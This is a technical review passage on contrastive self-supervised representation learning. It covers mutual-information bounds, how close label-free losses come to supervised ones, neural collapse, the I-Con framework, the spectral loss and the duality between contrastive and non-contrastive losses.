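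The limit for infinitely many negatives equals the average KL divergence between p and q minus the mutual information. Since KL divergence is never negative, the loss can never fall below log M minus the mutual information. Van den Oord and colleagues gave the corresponding bound for a set of K candidates:

mutual information ≥ log K − loss

Reducing the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between views. Many researchers concluded that contrastive learning works because it maximises that information.

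The loss cannot be negative, so the bound on mutual information cannot exceed log K, which is 8.3 nats for 4,096 candidates and 9.0 for SimCLR's default of 8,191. On ImageNet, even with perfect matching, the bound would be too low to establish that the views share 14.1 nats.

The estimate is also too low when the true mutual information doesn't exceed the bound's ceiling. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) considered a case in which the true value is 2 bits. The best possible network would give an estimate of at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates, where the ceiling is also 2 bits, and at most 1.93 bits with 64. They proved that the estimate stays below the true value for any finite number of candidates.

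The choice of negatives can further weaken the link between the loss and mutual information. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) extends the bound to negatives drawn only from views that resemble the anchor. However, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues showed in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) that the estimate can exceed the true mutual information when the negatives in a batch depend on one another.

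Tschannen and colleagues also tested whether more information means better representations. They cut images of handwritten digits in half, trained one network on the top halves and another on the bottom halves with a contrastive loss, and used a linear probe to recognise the digit from the top half's representation. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half scored about 85%.

In one experiment, the networks were invertible by design, so their input could always be reconstructed exactly from their output. The mutual information between the two representations therefore stayed the same throughout training, but classification accuracy still rose. Tschannen and colleagues then trained an invertible network of the same design to make the digits hard for a linear classifier. The classifier did worse on this network's output than on raw pixels, even though the network preserved just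 as much information. They compare its output to a losslessly compressed image file, which contains the whole picture but whose raw bits would probably be a poor input for a linear classifier.

Another experiment varied the critic, the function that scores a pair of representations. A more flexible critic can give a tighter bound. The most flexible one, a small neural network that took both representations as input, gave accuracy barely above that of raw pixels, while a simple bilinear critic gave the best accuracy and the loosest bound. The difference in tightness appeared in a related estimator rather than in InfoNCE, whose estimate was close to its ceiling with every critic.

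Finally, they trained convolutional and fully connected networks to reach the same value of the bound. The convolutional networks gave clearly better representations, even though both types scored about 94% when trained with labels. These were small networks on simple images, but the results from the invertible networks still show that mutual information alone cannot explain the quality of a representation, since networks with identical information differed widely in quality.

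Ryu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by repairing the estimate. They added one more possible answer to the matching task, "none of these candidates is the partner", with a fixed score. This removes the free term c(x), so the network learns the ratio itself. In their tests on synthetic data, digits and text, the repaired loss gave the most accurate estimates of mutual information. On CIFAR-100, however, a linear probe scored 65.74% with the repair and 65.98% without it. Ryu and colleagues suggest that c(x) is either nearly constant or irrelevant to representation quality. SimCLR's similarity is symmetric, which is a good reason to expect c(x) to be nearly constant.

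### A mismatch for the hardest negatives

Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, object to the form of the loss. They model matching as adding random noise to each candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. The softmax gives the correct probability of picking each candidate if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit. But cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and the hardest negatives have scores close to that limit.

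With many candidates, the outcome depends on the highest scores, and extreme-value theory describes how such maxima behave. A shape parameter of zero indicates the Gumbel type, and a negative one indicates a hard upper limit. Erol and colleagues estimated this parameter at −0.39 from the highest negative-pair similarities in a trained network.

They then tested whether this matters for picking the partner by replacing the similarity s in the softmax with a blend of s and −log(1 − s), which grows without limit as s approaches 1. They fitted the blend and the temperature on some batches and tested them on others. The best blends gave the log term a weight of 0.33 to 0.50 and raised the probability of the true partner by a factor of 1.25 to 1.43 on a typical anchor.

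This result is compatible with the derivation from Bayes' rule, which makes no assumption about noise. A softmax over log-ratios is always correct, but using cosine similarity divided by a temperature as the log-ratio is questionable. The blend replaces that step and keeps the cross-entropy loss.

Their training method, WEINCE, sets the blend separately for each anchor from the similarities in the batch. On CIFAR-100, it raised linear-probe accuracy from 50.0% to 53.3% with a ResNet-18 and from 51.2% to 56.0% with a ResNet-50. Gains on STL-10, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with 32-by-32-pixel images were between 0.3 and 1.6 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a small vision transformer gained 3.4 points, but a ResNet-18 scored 30.7% with WEINCE and 30.8% without it.

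Erol and colleagues trained image models with both losses at a temperature of 0.5. Wang and Liu found that lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.3 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than 5 points, so a lower temperature might have achieved part of WEINCE's gain. Erol and colleagues also used small images, and it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to full-size ImageNet.

### What the optimum depends on

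The formula for the best similarity contains two distributions, p(y | x) and p(y), and a free term for the anchor. The photographs and the augmentations determine the positive-pair distribution p(y | x), and the choice of negatives determines p(y). Nothing else about the data, such as what the images show or how alike they look, affects the optimum.

Changing only the negatives can therefore change what a network learns. Van den Oord and colleagues trained networks on speech to pick out the sound that came next in a recording, then used a linear probe to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech. The probe scored 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. One explanation, based on the ratio, is that the voice alone helps to identify the partner among mixed speakers, but when every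 candidate has the same voice, it is as common among negatives as among partners and cancels out of the ratio.

The formula also shows that the loss determines little when views of different images do not overlap. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* proves that, without augmentations, the loss of an instance classifier with a memory bank stays the same however the images swap embeddings. Wang and Liu make the same point about augmented images that swap places together with all their views. If no view of a dog could also be a view of a wolf or a teapot, the ratio is zero for both, and the optimum does not favor placing the dog nearer to the wolf than to the teapot.

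## How close label-free contrastive training is to training with class labels

SimCLR's loss pushes apart the representations of photographs of two different dogs, because each is a negative for the other. Yet linear probes on its backbone recognise ImageNet's classes well. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025) explain this in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* by comparing the label-free loss with one that uses class labels to exclude negatives from the anchor's class. When there are many classes, few negatives share the anchor's class, so excluding them hardly changes the loss.

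### Two losses that differ in one sum

Their starting point is the decoupled contrastive loss, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2022. For anchor i with partner p, it is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₚ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ) / τ) ], with k running over all views of the other images.

The decoupled loss differs from SimCLR's only in leaving the partner out of the sum in the denominator. The fraction can therefore exceed 1 and the loss can be negative, so it is not strictly a cross-entropy. In the earlier example, the dog's ear had similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 and 0.0 to two views of the bicycle. At a temperature of 0.5, SimCLR's loss was 0.41, and the decoupled loss is −0.69. The difference between the two losses shrinks toward zero as negatives are added.

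The supervised version has the same formula, except that k runs only over views of images from other classes. Luthra, Yang and Galanti call it the negatives-only supervised contrastive loss. It uses labels only to remove same-class images from the negatives, and has no term that pulls together different images of the same class, such as two different dogs.

Suppose the batch also contains a second dog, whose two views have similarities 0.6 and 0.4 to the ear. The decoupled loss counts both views as negatives, so it rises from −0.69 to 0.48. The negatives-only loss excludes them and stays at −0.69.

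### A bound on the difference

The two losses have the same numerator, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. For each anchor, the difference is

log(1 + S / D)

where S is the sum of the exponentials for other images of the anchor's class, and D is the sum for images of all other classes. In the example, S is 5.55 and D is 2.49, which gives the difference of 1.17.

Luthra, Yang and Galanti define both losses without a temperature, which amounts to a temperature of 1. Every exponential then lies between 1/e and e. Suppose the dataset has N images, with K views of each and at most n_max images in any class. Then S has at most K n_max terms, each no larger than e, and D has at least K (N − n_max) terms, each no smaller than 1/e. Therefore

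0 ≤ decoupled loss − negatives-only loss ≤ log(1 + n_max e² / (N − n_max))

With C classes of equal size, n_max / (N − n_max) is 1 / (C − 1), so the bound is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. The bound holds for any network, trained or not, and for any images and augmentations. The proof also covers the version of the loss that keeps the partner in the sum.

Whether 0.60 is a large difference depends on how much training can change the loss. A network that maps every view to the same point has a decoupled loss of log M, where M is the number of negatives. At a temperature of 1, the lowest possible loss is about log M − 1, because the partner's similarity is at most 1 and the average similarity among many unit vectors cannot be far below zero. Training can therefore lower the loss by about 1 nat. The bound for 10 classes is more than half of that range, and the bound for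 1,000 classes is less than 1% of it.

Luthra, Yang and Galanti measured the difference in double-width ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house-number digits and mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes). The decoupled loss stayed above the negatives-only loss throughout training, as it must, and the two were closer on the datasets with 100 classes. They also trained networks on random subsets of the classes, drawing five subsets of each size. The difference shrank as the number of classes grew and stayed below the bound at every checkpoint.

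They then trained a second network directly on the negatives-only loss and evaluated both networks on that loss. The two values were close, so training without labels lowered the supervised loss almost as far as training on it did. But with 100 labelled images per class, linear probes on the label-free networks scored 86.3% on CIFAR-10, 61.7% on CIFAR-100 and 72.9% on mini-ImageNet, compared with 95.6%, 73.7% and 81.3% for the networks trained with labels. Good and bad networks differ little in this loss, so a small difference in it can go with a gap of 8 to 12 points in accuracy.

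### The bound holds for meaningless labels too

The bound depends on the labels only through the size of the largest class. Shuffling ImageNet's labels would turn each class into a random mixture of dogs, teapots and bicycles, but the class sizes would stay the same, so the bound would still be 0.007. Luthra, Yang and Galanti point out that the inequality holds for every such labelling at once, and consider this a strength.

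Being within 0.007 of the supervised loss is not enough to make a network group images by class. The same bound holds for the shuffled classes and for every other division into 1,000 equal parts, and one network cannot group images by all of them. The bound does show that treating same-class images as negatives does little harm at a temperature of 1, which removes one objection to label-free training. But the clusters must match kinds of object because of something that distinguishes real classes from random ones, such as the augmentations or the network's inductive bias.

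### Lower temperatures

The factor e² in the bound comes from a temperature of 1. At a temperature τ it becomes exp(2/τ), so the bound for balanced classes is log(1 + exp(2/τ) / (C − 1)). The largest conceivable improvement over a useless network also changes, from 1 nat to 1/τ nats.

| Temperature | Bound, 10 classes | Bound, 100 classes | Bound, 1,000 classes | Range of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
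| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 17.8 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 10 |

At a temperature of 0.1, which Chen and colleagues found best for SimCLR on ImageNet, the bound allows a difference of 13.1 nats even with 1,000 classes. This is more than the range of the loss, so the bound is uninformative. At a temperature of 0.5, the bound is informative for 1,000 classes but not for 10.

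The bound is a worst case, in which images of the anchor's class point exactly the same way as the anchor and all other images point the opposite way. No network can arrange this for every anchor when there are more than two classes. More realistically, suppose there are 1,000 classes and an anchor has similarity 0.5 to images of its own class and 0 to all others. The difference between the losses is 0.002 at a temperature of 1 and 0.14 at a temperature of 0.1. If the similarity within the class rises to 0.7, the difference at a temperature of 0.1 becomes 0.74. The difference therefore grows as the network groups images by class, and it grows faster at low temperatures. This fits the slight widening that Luthra, Yang and Galanti saw as training went on.

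### Similarity of the trained representations

Two networks with similar losses can still organise images differently, so Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) compared the representations themselves in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained one network on the decoupled loss and another on the negatives-only loss, with the same starting weights, batches and augmented views, so that only the loss differed.

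They compared the networks through their similarity tables, which list the cosine similarity between every pair of images in a fixed set. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well two such tables match after their averages are subtracted. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the correlation between the entries of the two tables. A score of 1 on either measure means that the same images are similar in both networks, even if the individual embeddings differ.

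*Self-Supervised Learning Supervised Learning* (Galanti and Luthra, 2026) reports the scores for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer after 300 passes through the data. The scores were 0.81 to 0.84 on CIFAR-10, 0.85 to 0.88 on mini-ImageNet and 0.91 to 0.93 on CIFAR-100, and were nearly the same for both kinds of network.

Shared starting weights and batches do not produce high CKA scores on their own. On Tiny-ImageNet, after 1,000 passes through the data, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti measured a CKA of 0.87 between the label-free network and one trained on the supervised negatives-only loss, but only 0.043 between the label-free network and one trained on a loss that pulls images of the same class together. The label-free network thus resembles a supervised network mainly when the supervised loss also matches views of individual images.

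The scores rose with the number of classes and were highest at a temperature of 1, the largest of the three tested. They fell when training went well beyond 1,000 passes. The two networks' weights moved apart during training even while their similarity tables stayed close, which is possible because very different weights can produce the same embeddings.

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti also proved a bound on how far apart the similarity tables can drift. It too contains the factor exp(2/τ), and a second factor grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. They acknowledge that the bound can become uninformative after the first few passes of large-scale training. The bound also includes an allowance for chance variation in how many images in a batch share the anchor's class. For a batch of 512, this allowance is at least 0.10, about a hundred times the term 1/C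 for 1,000 classes. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,000 therefore barely tightens the bound, although the measured similarity did rise with more classes.

The proof uses labels only to count how many images in a batch share a class, so it applies equally to shuffled labels. The natural control is a third network trained on the negatives-only loss with shuffled labels. If it resembled the label-free network as closely as the network trained with real labels does, the high scores would mean only that removing a few negatives changes little. If it resembled the label-free network less, real classes would matter in a way the theory does not yet explain.

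### Neural collapse

Late in training, networks trained with labels tend towards a regular arrangement that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and named neural collapse. The embeddings of each class concentrate near a single point, the class points spread out symmetrically, and the classifier's weight vectors line up with them (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026, *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*). With three classes, the points lie 120 degrees apart on a circle. With C classes, every pair of class points has similarity −1/(C − 1), so their directions are nearly perpendicular when C is large.

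Several supervised losses, including cross-entropy and mean squared error, are minimized by this arrangement. Luthra, Yang and Galanti proved that the negatives-only loss is too, although it never pulls different images of a class together. They assumed classes of equal size, at least C − 1 dimensions and a network that can place every view at any point. Intuitively, this happens because the loss pushes an image away only from images of other classes. The loss is lowest when a dog image sits where the pushes from all the bicycles, teapots and houses balance, and that point is the same for every dog.

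The label-free loss has a different minimum, which we can find by applying the same theorem with a separate label for every image. No two images then share a class, so the decoupled and negatives-only losses are identical. At this minimum, all views of an image are at one point and all images are equally far apart, so a dog is no closer to another dog than to a bicycle. A real network cannot reach this arrangement because it needs almost as many dimensions as there are images, and SimCLR's embeddings have 128. But the minimum shows that the label-free loss does not favour collapse by class.

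The loss penalises class collapse more heavily at low temperatures. Suppose a network with enough dimensions collapsed 1,000 large, equal classes to 1,000 symmetric points. At a temperature of 1, its decoupled loss would be 0.0007 nats above the minimum, and it would be the same if the 1,000 groups were random. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss would be 3.1 nats above the minimum, out of a range of 10. This agrees with Wang and Liu's finding that low temperatures push apart images of the same class.

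Training without labels produces some clustering by class, but mainly in the directions that matter for telling classes apart. Dog embeddings may differ from one another in many directions, but only variation along the line through the average dog embedding and the average bicycle embedding can make a classifier that picks the nearer average mistake a dog for a bicycle. Luthra, Yang and Galanti divided the variance along this line by the squared distance between the averages and called the result the directional class-distance-normalised variance. Training without labels cut it by about a factor of ten, while the corresponding measure for variance in all directions fell only modestly. Training on the negatives-only loss reduced both substantially.

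The directional variance limits the error of such a classifier. A dog is misclassified only if it lies more than halfway from the dogs' average towards the bicycles' average. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity falls far from its average, the probability of this is at most four times the directional variance. If the standard deviation along the line is a tenth of the distance between the averages, the directional variance is 0.01 and the error is at most 4%, however widely dogs vary in other directions. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti proved that no bound based on the variance alone can have a factor smaller than four. They extended the result to averages estimated from a few labelled images, and found the same directional collapse in other kinds of self-supervised training.

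They also proved that if the directional variance is small for two unrelated ways of dividing the same images in half, such as by shape and by colour, the corresponding lines must be nearly perpendicular. On synthetic images that varied in shape, size, colour and pattern, trained networks used nearly perpendicular directions for these factors. A representation can support many classifications at once if it collapses only along the relevant line for each. If it collapsed completely by shape, it would lose the colour, so full neural collapse conflicts with recovering latent factors.

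### Supervised contrastive learning

The negatives-only loss uses labels to remove negatives. Supervised contrastive learning, which Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses them to add positives. Jeong and Hero (2025), in *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning*, write the loss for anchor i as

−(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ) ]

where p runs over the set P of other examples in the batch with the anchor's label, and k runs over all other examples. It is SimCLR's loss averaged over several partners. Averaging pulls the anchor towards the average embedding of its class, so the loss acts directly on the variation within a class.

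Luthra, Mishra and Galanti trained ResNet-50 networks on four losses and fitted linear probes to each. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled, no labels | 90.2 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Negatives-only supervised | 94.1 | 68.4 | 72.6 | 45.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 94.7 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 48.7 |
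| Cross-entropy with labels | 93.4 | 68.0 | 74.0 | 52.6 |

Removing the same-class negatives improved results by 1.2 to 7.3 points. Adding same-class positives improved them further on every dataset, but ordinary cross-entropy did best on Tiny-ImageNet. In Jeong and Hero's tests with a smaller ResNet-18, supervised contrastive training beat cross-entropy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 grew to 5.8 points when they randomly permuted labels with probability 0.3.

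Jeong and Hero also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with only two labels, "animal" and "vehicle", and then fitted a linear classifier for the original ten classes. If the network had collapsed, mapping all images with the same label to a single point, no classifier could have scored above 20%. The linear classifier scored 74.4%. Even training that pulls together all images with the same label can therefore preserve much of the finer detail.

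Jeong and Hero showed that the supervised loss, unlike InfoNCE, does not by itself give a lower bound on mutual information, in this case between images and labels. They added a correction term that restored the bound and raised accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

### Deriving the contrastive loss from class prototypes

The bound of Luthra, Yang and Galanti compares two finished losses. Lee (2025), in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, instead starts from a supervised objective and derives a contrastive loss by removing the labels. The objective resembles cross-entropy with class prototypes, but only the most similar wrong prototype counts. For a view with embedding z and class y, it is

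−sim(z, μ_y) + λ max sim(z, μ_y′)

where μ_y is the average embedding of class y, the maximum is over all other classes y′, and λ sets the strength of the repulsion.

Without labels, we can't compute a class prototype, such as the average embedding of all dogs. Lee replaces it with the average embedding of augmented views of the same photograph. If the angle between z and this average is less than 90 degrees, the average similarity between z and the individual views is a lower bound on the similarity between z and their average. Raising the similarity between pairs of views therefore raises a lower bound on the similarity to the substitute prototype.

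For the repulsion, Lee assumes that all classes are equally common and replaces the maximum over prototypes with a smooth version, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over individual images. The temperature controls how closely the smooth version follows the maximum. Together, the two steps give the decoupled contrastive loss, with an adjustable weight on the repulsion.

Both steps replace a quantity with an upper bound, so lowering the contrastive loss need not lower the supervised objective. The bound on the repulsion is loose at high temperatures because it includes an extra term of at least τ log n, where n is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, τ log n is about 3.5 at the temperature of 0.5 that Lee used and about 0.7 at 0.1, while the similarity being bounded cannot exceed 1. Lowering the temperature therefore tightens Lee's approximation, but it loosens the bound of Luthra,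 Yang and Galanti.

Label-free contrastive training replaces the mean embedding of a class with the mean embedding of one image's views. Lee measured the average distance between these two means, called prototype representation bias. Unlike the bound on the losses, this measure distinguishes real classes from shuffled ones. If a network places dogs near one another, a dog's views lie close to the average dog embedding, but the average of a random mixture of photographs lies near the centre of all the embeddings, far from the views of any one photograph.

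Lee trained SimCLR on ImageNet with six sets of augmentations. SimCLR's standard set had the lowest bias and the highest accuracy. Removing blur or colour distortion, or adding rotation, noise or cut-out patches, did not improve on it. Lower bias generally went with higher accuracy, which is evidence that the augmentations help determine how well label-free training approximates training with labels, though six sets are few. Computing the bias also requires labels, which the method is meant to do without.

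## Why other self-supervised losses share the same structure

Supervised and label-free contrastive losses use the same softmax and differ mainly in which images count as the anchor's positives. *I-Con* (Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to 23 methods, including some for classification, clustering and dimensionality reduction. In this framework, each method combines a rule for which data points count as neighbours with a way of predicting neighbours from the embeddings.

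### One loss and two choices

For a data point i, let p(j | i) be the probability that point j is its neighbour according to the training signal, and let q(j | i) be the probability that the embeddings imply. The I-Con loss is the average over all points of

KL(p, q) = Σⱼ p(j | i) log [ p(j | i) / q(j | i) ]

In most methods p stays fixed during training, so minimising the KL divergence also minimises the cross-entropy.

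In SimCLR, p puts all its probability on the anchor's other view, so its entropy is zero and the KL divergence equals the NT-Xent loss. In supervised contrastive learning, p is spread equally over all the anchor's partners in the batch. With four partners, its entropy is log 4, so the loss cannot fall below about 1.39 even if q matches p exactly.

| Method | p: who counts as a neighbour | q: how the model predicts neighbours |
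|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | The other view of the same image | Softmax of cosine similarities over the other views |
| Supervised cross-entropy | The prototype of the correct class | Softmax of dot products over all class prototypes |
| Stochastic neighbour embedding | Points close by in the original data, weighted by a bell curve | Points close by on the map, weighted by a bell curve |
| Mutual-information clustering | Augmented copies or nearest neighbours, equally | A random member of the same cluster |

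Hinton and Roweis introduced stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE) in 2002 to draw maps of data. SNE gives each item, such as a photograph, a position on the map and moves the positions until items that were close in the original data are close on the map. SimCLR's q has the same form as SNE's neighbour probabilities on the map, because exp(sim/τ) traces a bell curve around the anchor's embedding. SimCLR is therefore a version of SNE in which augmentations define the neighbours and a network computes the positions. The network can also place new images.

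An improvement to one method can then be tried on another. t-SNE, a later version of SNE, replaced the bell curve on the map with a curve that falls off more slowly, which leaves more room between clusters. Hu and colleagues made the same change to SimCLR in 2023. When Alshammari and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-34, linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.8% to 91.0%. But the baseline was weak, since a larger network that Luthra, Mishra and Galanti trained without labels scored 90.2% with an ordinary softmax. On CIFAR-100, which the ResNet-34 had not seen in training, linear-probe accuracy rose from 31.8% to 39.0%, while nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 40.3% to 30.8%.

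### A clustering method built from the scheme

In the clustering row, q(j | i) is the probability of drawing j at random from i's cluster. If every image shares a cluster with its neighbours, an image's loss is the logarithm of its cluster's size, up to a constant. Putting all 1.28 million ImageNet images in one cluster would give a loss of 14.1, and 1,000 equal clusters would give 7.2. The loss is therefore lower with many clusters of similar size, as long as they do not separate neighbours. Earlier methods, such as TEMI and SCAN, needed an extra term to keep clusters balanced.

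Alshammari and colleagues combined this q with neighbours from contrastive learning. They froze DINO, a self-supervised network, and trained a linear layer on top to assign images to clusters. An image's neighbours were its augmented copies, its three nearest neighbours in DINO's features, and images a few steps away along nearest-neighbour links. They also spread a share of p evenly over the other images, because some images that the method treats as unrelated belong together. This is the same label smoothing that DIET needed, and the best shares were again large, at 0.6 to 0.8.

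They scored the clusters on ImageNet by matching each one to a class to maximize agreement with the labels. The figures are accuracies in percent for three sizes of DINO network.

| Method | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 51.8 | 52.3 | 53.4 |
| SCAN | 49.2 | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| TEMI | 56.8 | 58.6 | not reported |
| New loss alone | 55.5 | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| New loss with smoothing and extra neighbours | 57.8 | 64.8 | 67.5 |

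The abstract reports an 8% gain. The gain over the best earlier method in each column ranges from 1.0 points with the small network to 7.4 with the large one. With the base network, the loss alone accounts for 4.4 points of the 6.1-point gain.

The result shows that the scheme can help find useful combinations nobody had tried. It is weaker evidence that the scheme explains why the older methods work, because p and q can be almost any distributions. Some of the 23 methods also fit only loosely. For k-means, the proof swaps p and q inside the KL divergence and adds an entropy term. Principal component analysis appears only as the bell curve becomes infinitely wide.

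### Replacing the KL divergence

If these methods work by matching q to p, other measures of mismatch might also work. *Beyond I-Con* (Shone, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests total variation, the Hellinger distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. These three are bounded, whereas KL divergence grows without limit as q approaches zero for a true neighbour. If the model gives an image's only neighbour a probability of 0.001, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the total variation is 0.999, close to its maximum of 1.

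In ImageNet clustering, replacing KL with total variation raised accuracy from 64.8% to 65.1% with the base network and from 67.5% to 68.4% with the large one, but lowered it from 57.8% to 55.9% with the small one. In supervised contrastive training on CIFAR-10, linear probes scored 90.0% with KL, 90.8% with Jensen–Shannon and 83.2% with total variation. In SNE maps of CIFAR-10, classes overlapped heavily with KL and were better separated with the other three divergences. Shone and colleagues suggest that KL crowds the clusters together because it steeply penalises placing neighbours far apart.

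These tests show that KL is not essential for learning useful representations, but they did not include SimCLR, where replacing KL would change which predictions minimize the loss. SimCLR trains on one sampled partner at a time. Suppose the anchor is a crop of blank wall whose partner is candidate A in 60% of draws and candidate B in 40%. If q is the probability the model assigns to the sampled partner, the average of −log q is lowest when the model assigns 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which are the true probabilities. Total variation is 1 − q, and its average is lowest when A gets all the probability. The result that the best similarity is the logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y) therefore depends on the logarithm in the loss. Supervised contrastive training does not have this problem, because the labels supply all of p at once.

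### The spectral contrastive loss

Some self-supervised losses have no softmax or logarithm, yet they use the same information about pairs. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) represent that information as a graph in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. Every possible view of every possible photograph is a node, and the link between two views is weighted by the probability that augmenting a random photograph twice yields that pair. Photographs of two very different French bulldogs may share no view, but a chain of photographs of intermediate bulldogs can connect them. A crop of a dog and a crop of a cat are almost never linked.

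We can write the weights as a matrix with a row and a column for each view, and divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two views' probabilities. HaoChen and colleagues look for embeddings whose dot products, scaled in the same way, reproduce this matrix with the smallest squared error. Nobody could store such a matrix, but when they expanded the squared error, it became, up to a constant,

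−2 E[ f(x) · f(x⁺) ] + E[ (f(x) · f(x⁻))² ]

where f(x) is the embedding of a view, x⁺ is its partner and x⁻ is an independent view. A training program can estimate both averages from a batch. The first term pulls partners together, and the second pushes the dot products of unrelated views towards zero.

To find the best dot product s for a particular pair of views x and y, we can collect the terms that contain it:

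−2 p(x, y) s + p(x) p(y) s²

This is a parabola with its lowest point at s = p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)), which equals p(y | x)/p(y). The spectral loss therefore fits the same ratio as SimCLR, but without the logarithm. In the earlier example, the best dot products are the ratios themselves, 2 for the crop of white wall and 100 for the crop of the dog's tail, while SimCLR's best scores are their logarithms, 0.69 and 4.61, plus a constant. For two views that never occur as partners, the spectral loss is lowest when their embeddings are perpendicular, which a network can produce if its embeddings have enough dimensions, whereas SimCLR's best score is minus infinity.

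A network with k outputs cannot reproduce the whole matrix, and at best keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors vary little between linked views. If the graph consisted of k separate pieces, they would identify the piece each view belongs to. Spectral clustering, an older method for dividing graphs, uses the same eigenvectors.

HaoChen and colleagues use this to bound a linear probe's error by α/ρ², up to constants and logarithms. Here α is the error rate of the best possible classifier given a single view, and ρ measures how many links one must cut to divide the graph into about k/2 pieces. The proof treats the labels as a function on the graph. Partners rarely have different labels, so the function hardly changes along links. It is therefore close to a weighted sum of the top eigenvectors, which a linear probe can compute.

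Unlike the bound of Luthra, Yang and Galanti, this bound distinguishes real classes from shuffled ones, because shuffling the labels would often put linked photographs in different classes. It assumes that the network can represent a minimiser of the loss. It also applies to the graph of all possible photographs, since two images in a training set almost never share a view. The guarantee for a finite training set therefore depends on how the network generalises.

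The spectral loss performed about as well as SimCLR. After 100 passes through ImageNet with a batch size of 384, it reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with a published 66.5% for SimCLR. After 800 passes, the spectral loss led by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, SimCLR was ahead after 200 and 400 passes and behind after 800.

### Losses without negatives

The embeddings of a batch form a table with one row per image and one column per number in the embedding. VICReg and Barlow Twins, both from 2021, compare the columns of this table instead of the rows that SimCLR compares, so they do not compare an image with other images.

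VICReg is named for the variance, invariance and covariance terms in its loss. The invariance term is the squared distance between the embeddings of two views of an image. The variance term penalises any embedding dimension whose standard deviation over the batch is below 1, so a network that mapped every image to the same point would receive the full penalty. The covariance term penalises dimensions that vary together across the batch. Without it, the network could avoid the variance penalty by computing one number for each image and repeating it in every dimension.

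Barlow Twins takes one table for the first views and another for the second, and computes the correlation between every column of one and every column of the other. Its loss pushes the correlations between matching columns towards 1 and all others towards 0. The first part makes the views agree, and the second stops the columns from repeating one another.

Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, connect these losses to older ways of embedding a graph. They describe the training signal as a matrix G, with a 1 where two inputs are views of the same image and a 0 elsewhere. VICReg's invariance term sums the squared distances between embeddings linked in G. If the variance and covariance terms are held at zero, minimising it is Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that gives the nodes of a graph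 coordinates so that linked nodes are close. Barlow Twins corresponds to a nonlinear form of canonical correlation analysis, which here finds the features of the first and second views that correlate most strongly.

In the same notation, SimCLR's loss is the cross-entropy between the rows of G and the softmax of the similarities. But Balestriero and LeCun derive SimCLR's best embeddings after replacing the softmax with a simpler function of distance and the cross-entropy with a squared error. The modified version resembles ISOMAP, which preserves distances measured along a graph.

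They prove that a linear probe on any of the three optimal representations can fit a task perfectly if and only if the task's labels are weighted sums of the eigenvectors that G determines. When G suits the task poorly, they recommend VICReg, because with a weak invariance term it can use all the dimensions of its embedding, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins use only as many as G supports. The recommendation is less certain for the real SimCLR, because the formula behind it was derived for the substitute.

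### The duality and its test on ImageNet

Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022) compare the two kinds of repulsion directly in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*. Their contrastive criterion sums the squared dot products between different rows of the embedding table, and their non-contrastive criterion does the same for different columns.

Suppose three images have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The dot products between different rows are 0, 1 and 1. Counting each pair in both orders, their squares add up to 4. The squared lengths of the rows are 1, 1 and 2, and the squares of these add up to 6. The two columns have a dot product of 1, which contributes 2, and squared lengths of 2 and 2, which contribute 8. Both totals are 10. This holds for any table:

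contrastive criterion + Σ (row length)⁴ = non-contrastive criterion + Σ (column length)⁴

If all rows have the same fixed length and all columns do too, both sums of fourth powers are constant. The two criteria then differ only by a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. Most methods fix only the row lengths or only the column lengths. Garrido and colleagues show that the gap between the criteria is still bounded in that case.

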